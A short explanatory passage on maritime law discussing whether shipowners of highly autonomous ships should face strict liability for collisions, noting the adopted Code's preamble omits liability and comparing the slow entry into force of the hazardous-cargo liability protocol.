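During the safety committee's debate in May, one government wanted the Code's preamble to stress the importance of liability, including possible strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy. Under strict liability, the shipowner would pay without the fisherman having to prove fault, even if the ship had stayed inside its envelope and nobody could have seen the boat. The adopted preamble doesn't mention liability.

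Strict liability suits unreported manoeuvres well, because the victim has the least access to the log and the company can insure against the loss. Owners could object that a crewless ship would then face a harsher rule than a conventional ship in the same collision, even if it was safer overall. Strict liability also wouldn't settle whether the master or operator should be punished, so investigators would still need to know what each of them had been told.

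A new treaty could take a long time. Shipping already has strict liability for some kinds of pollution, and governments agreed in 2010 on a protocol to extend it to hazardous cargoes. BIMCO expects the protocol to enter into force in November 2027, 17 years later.
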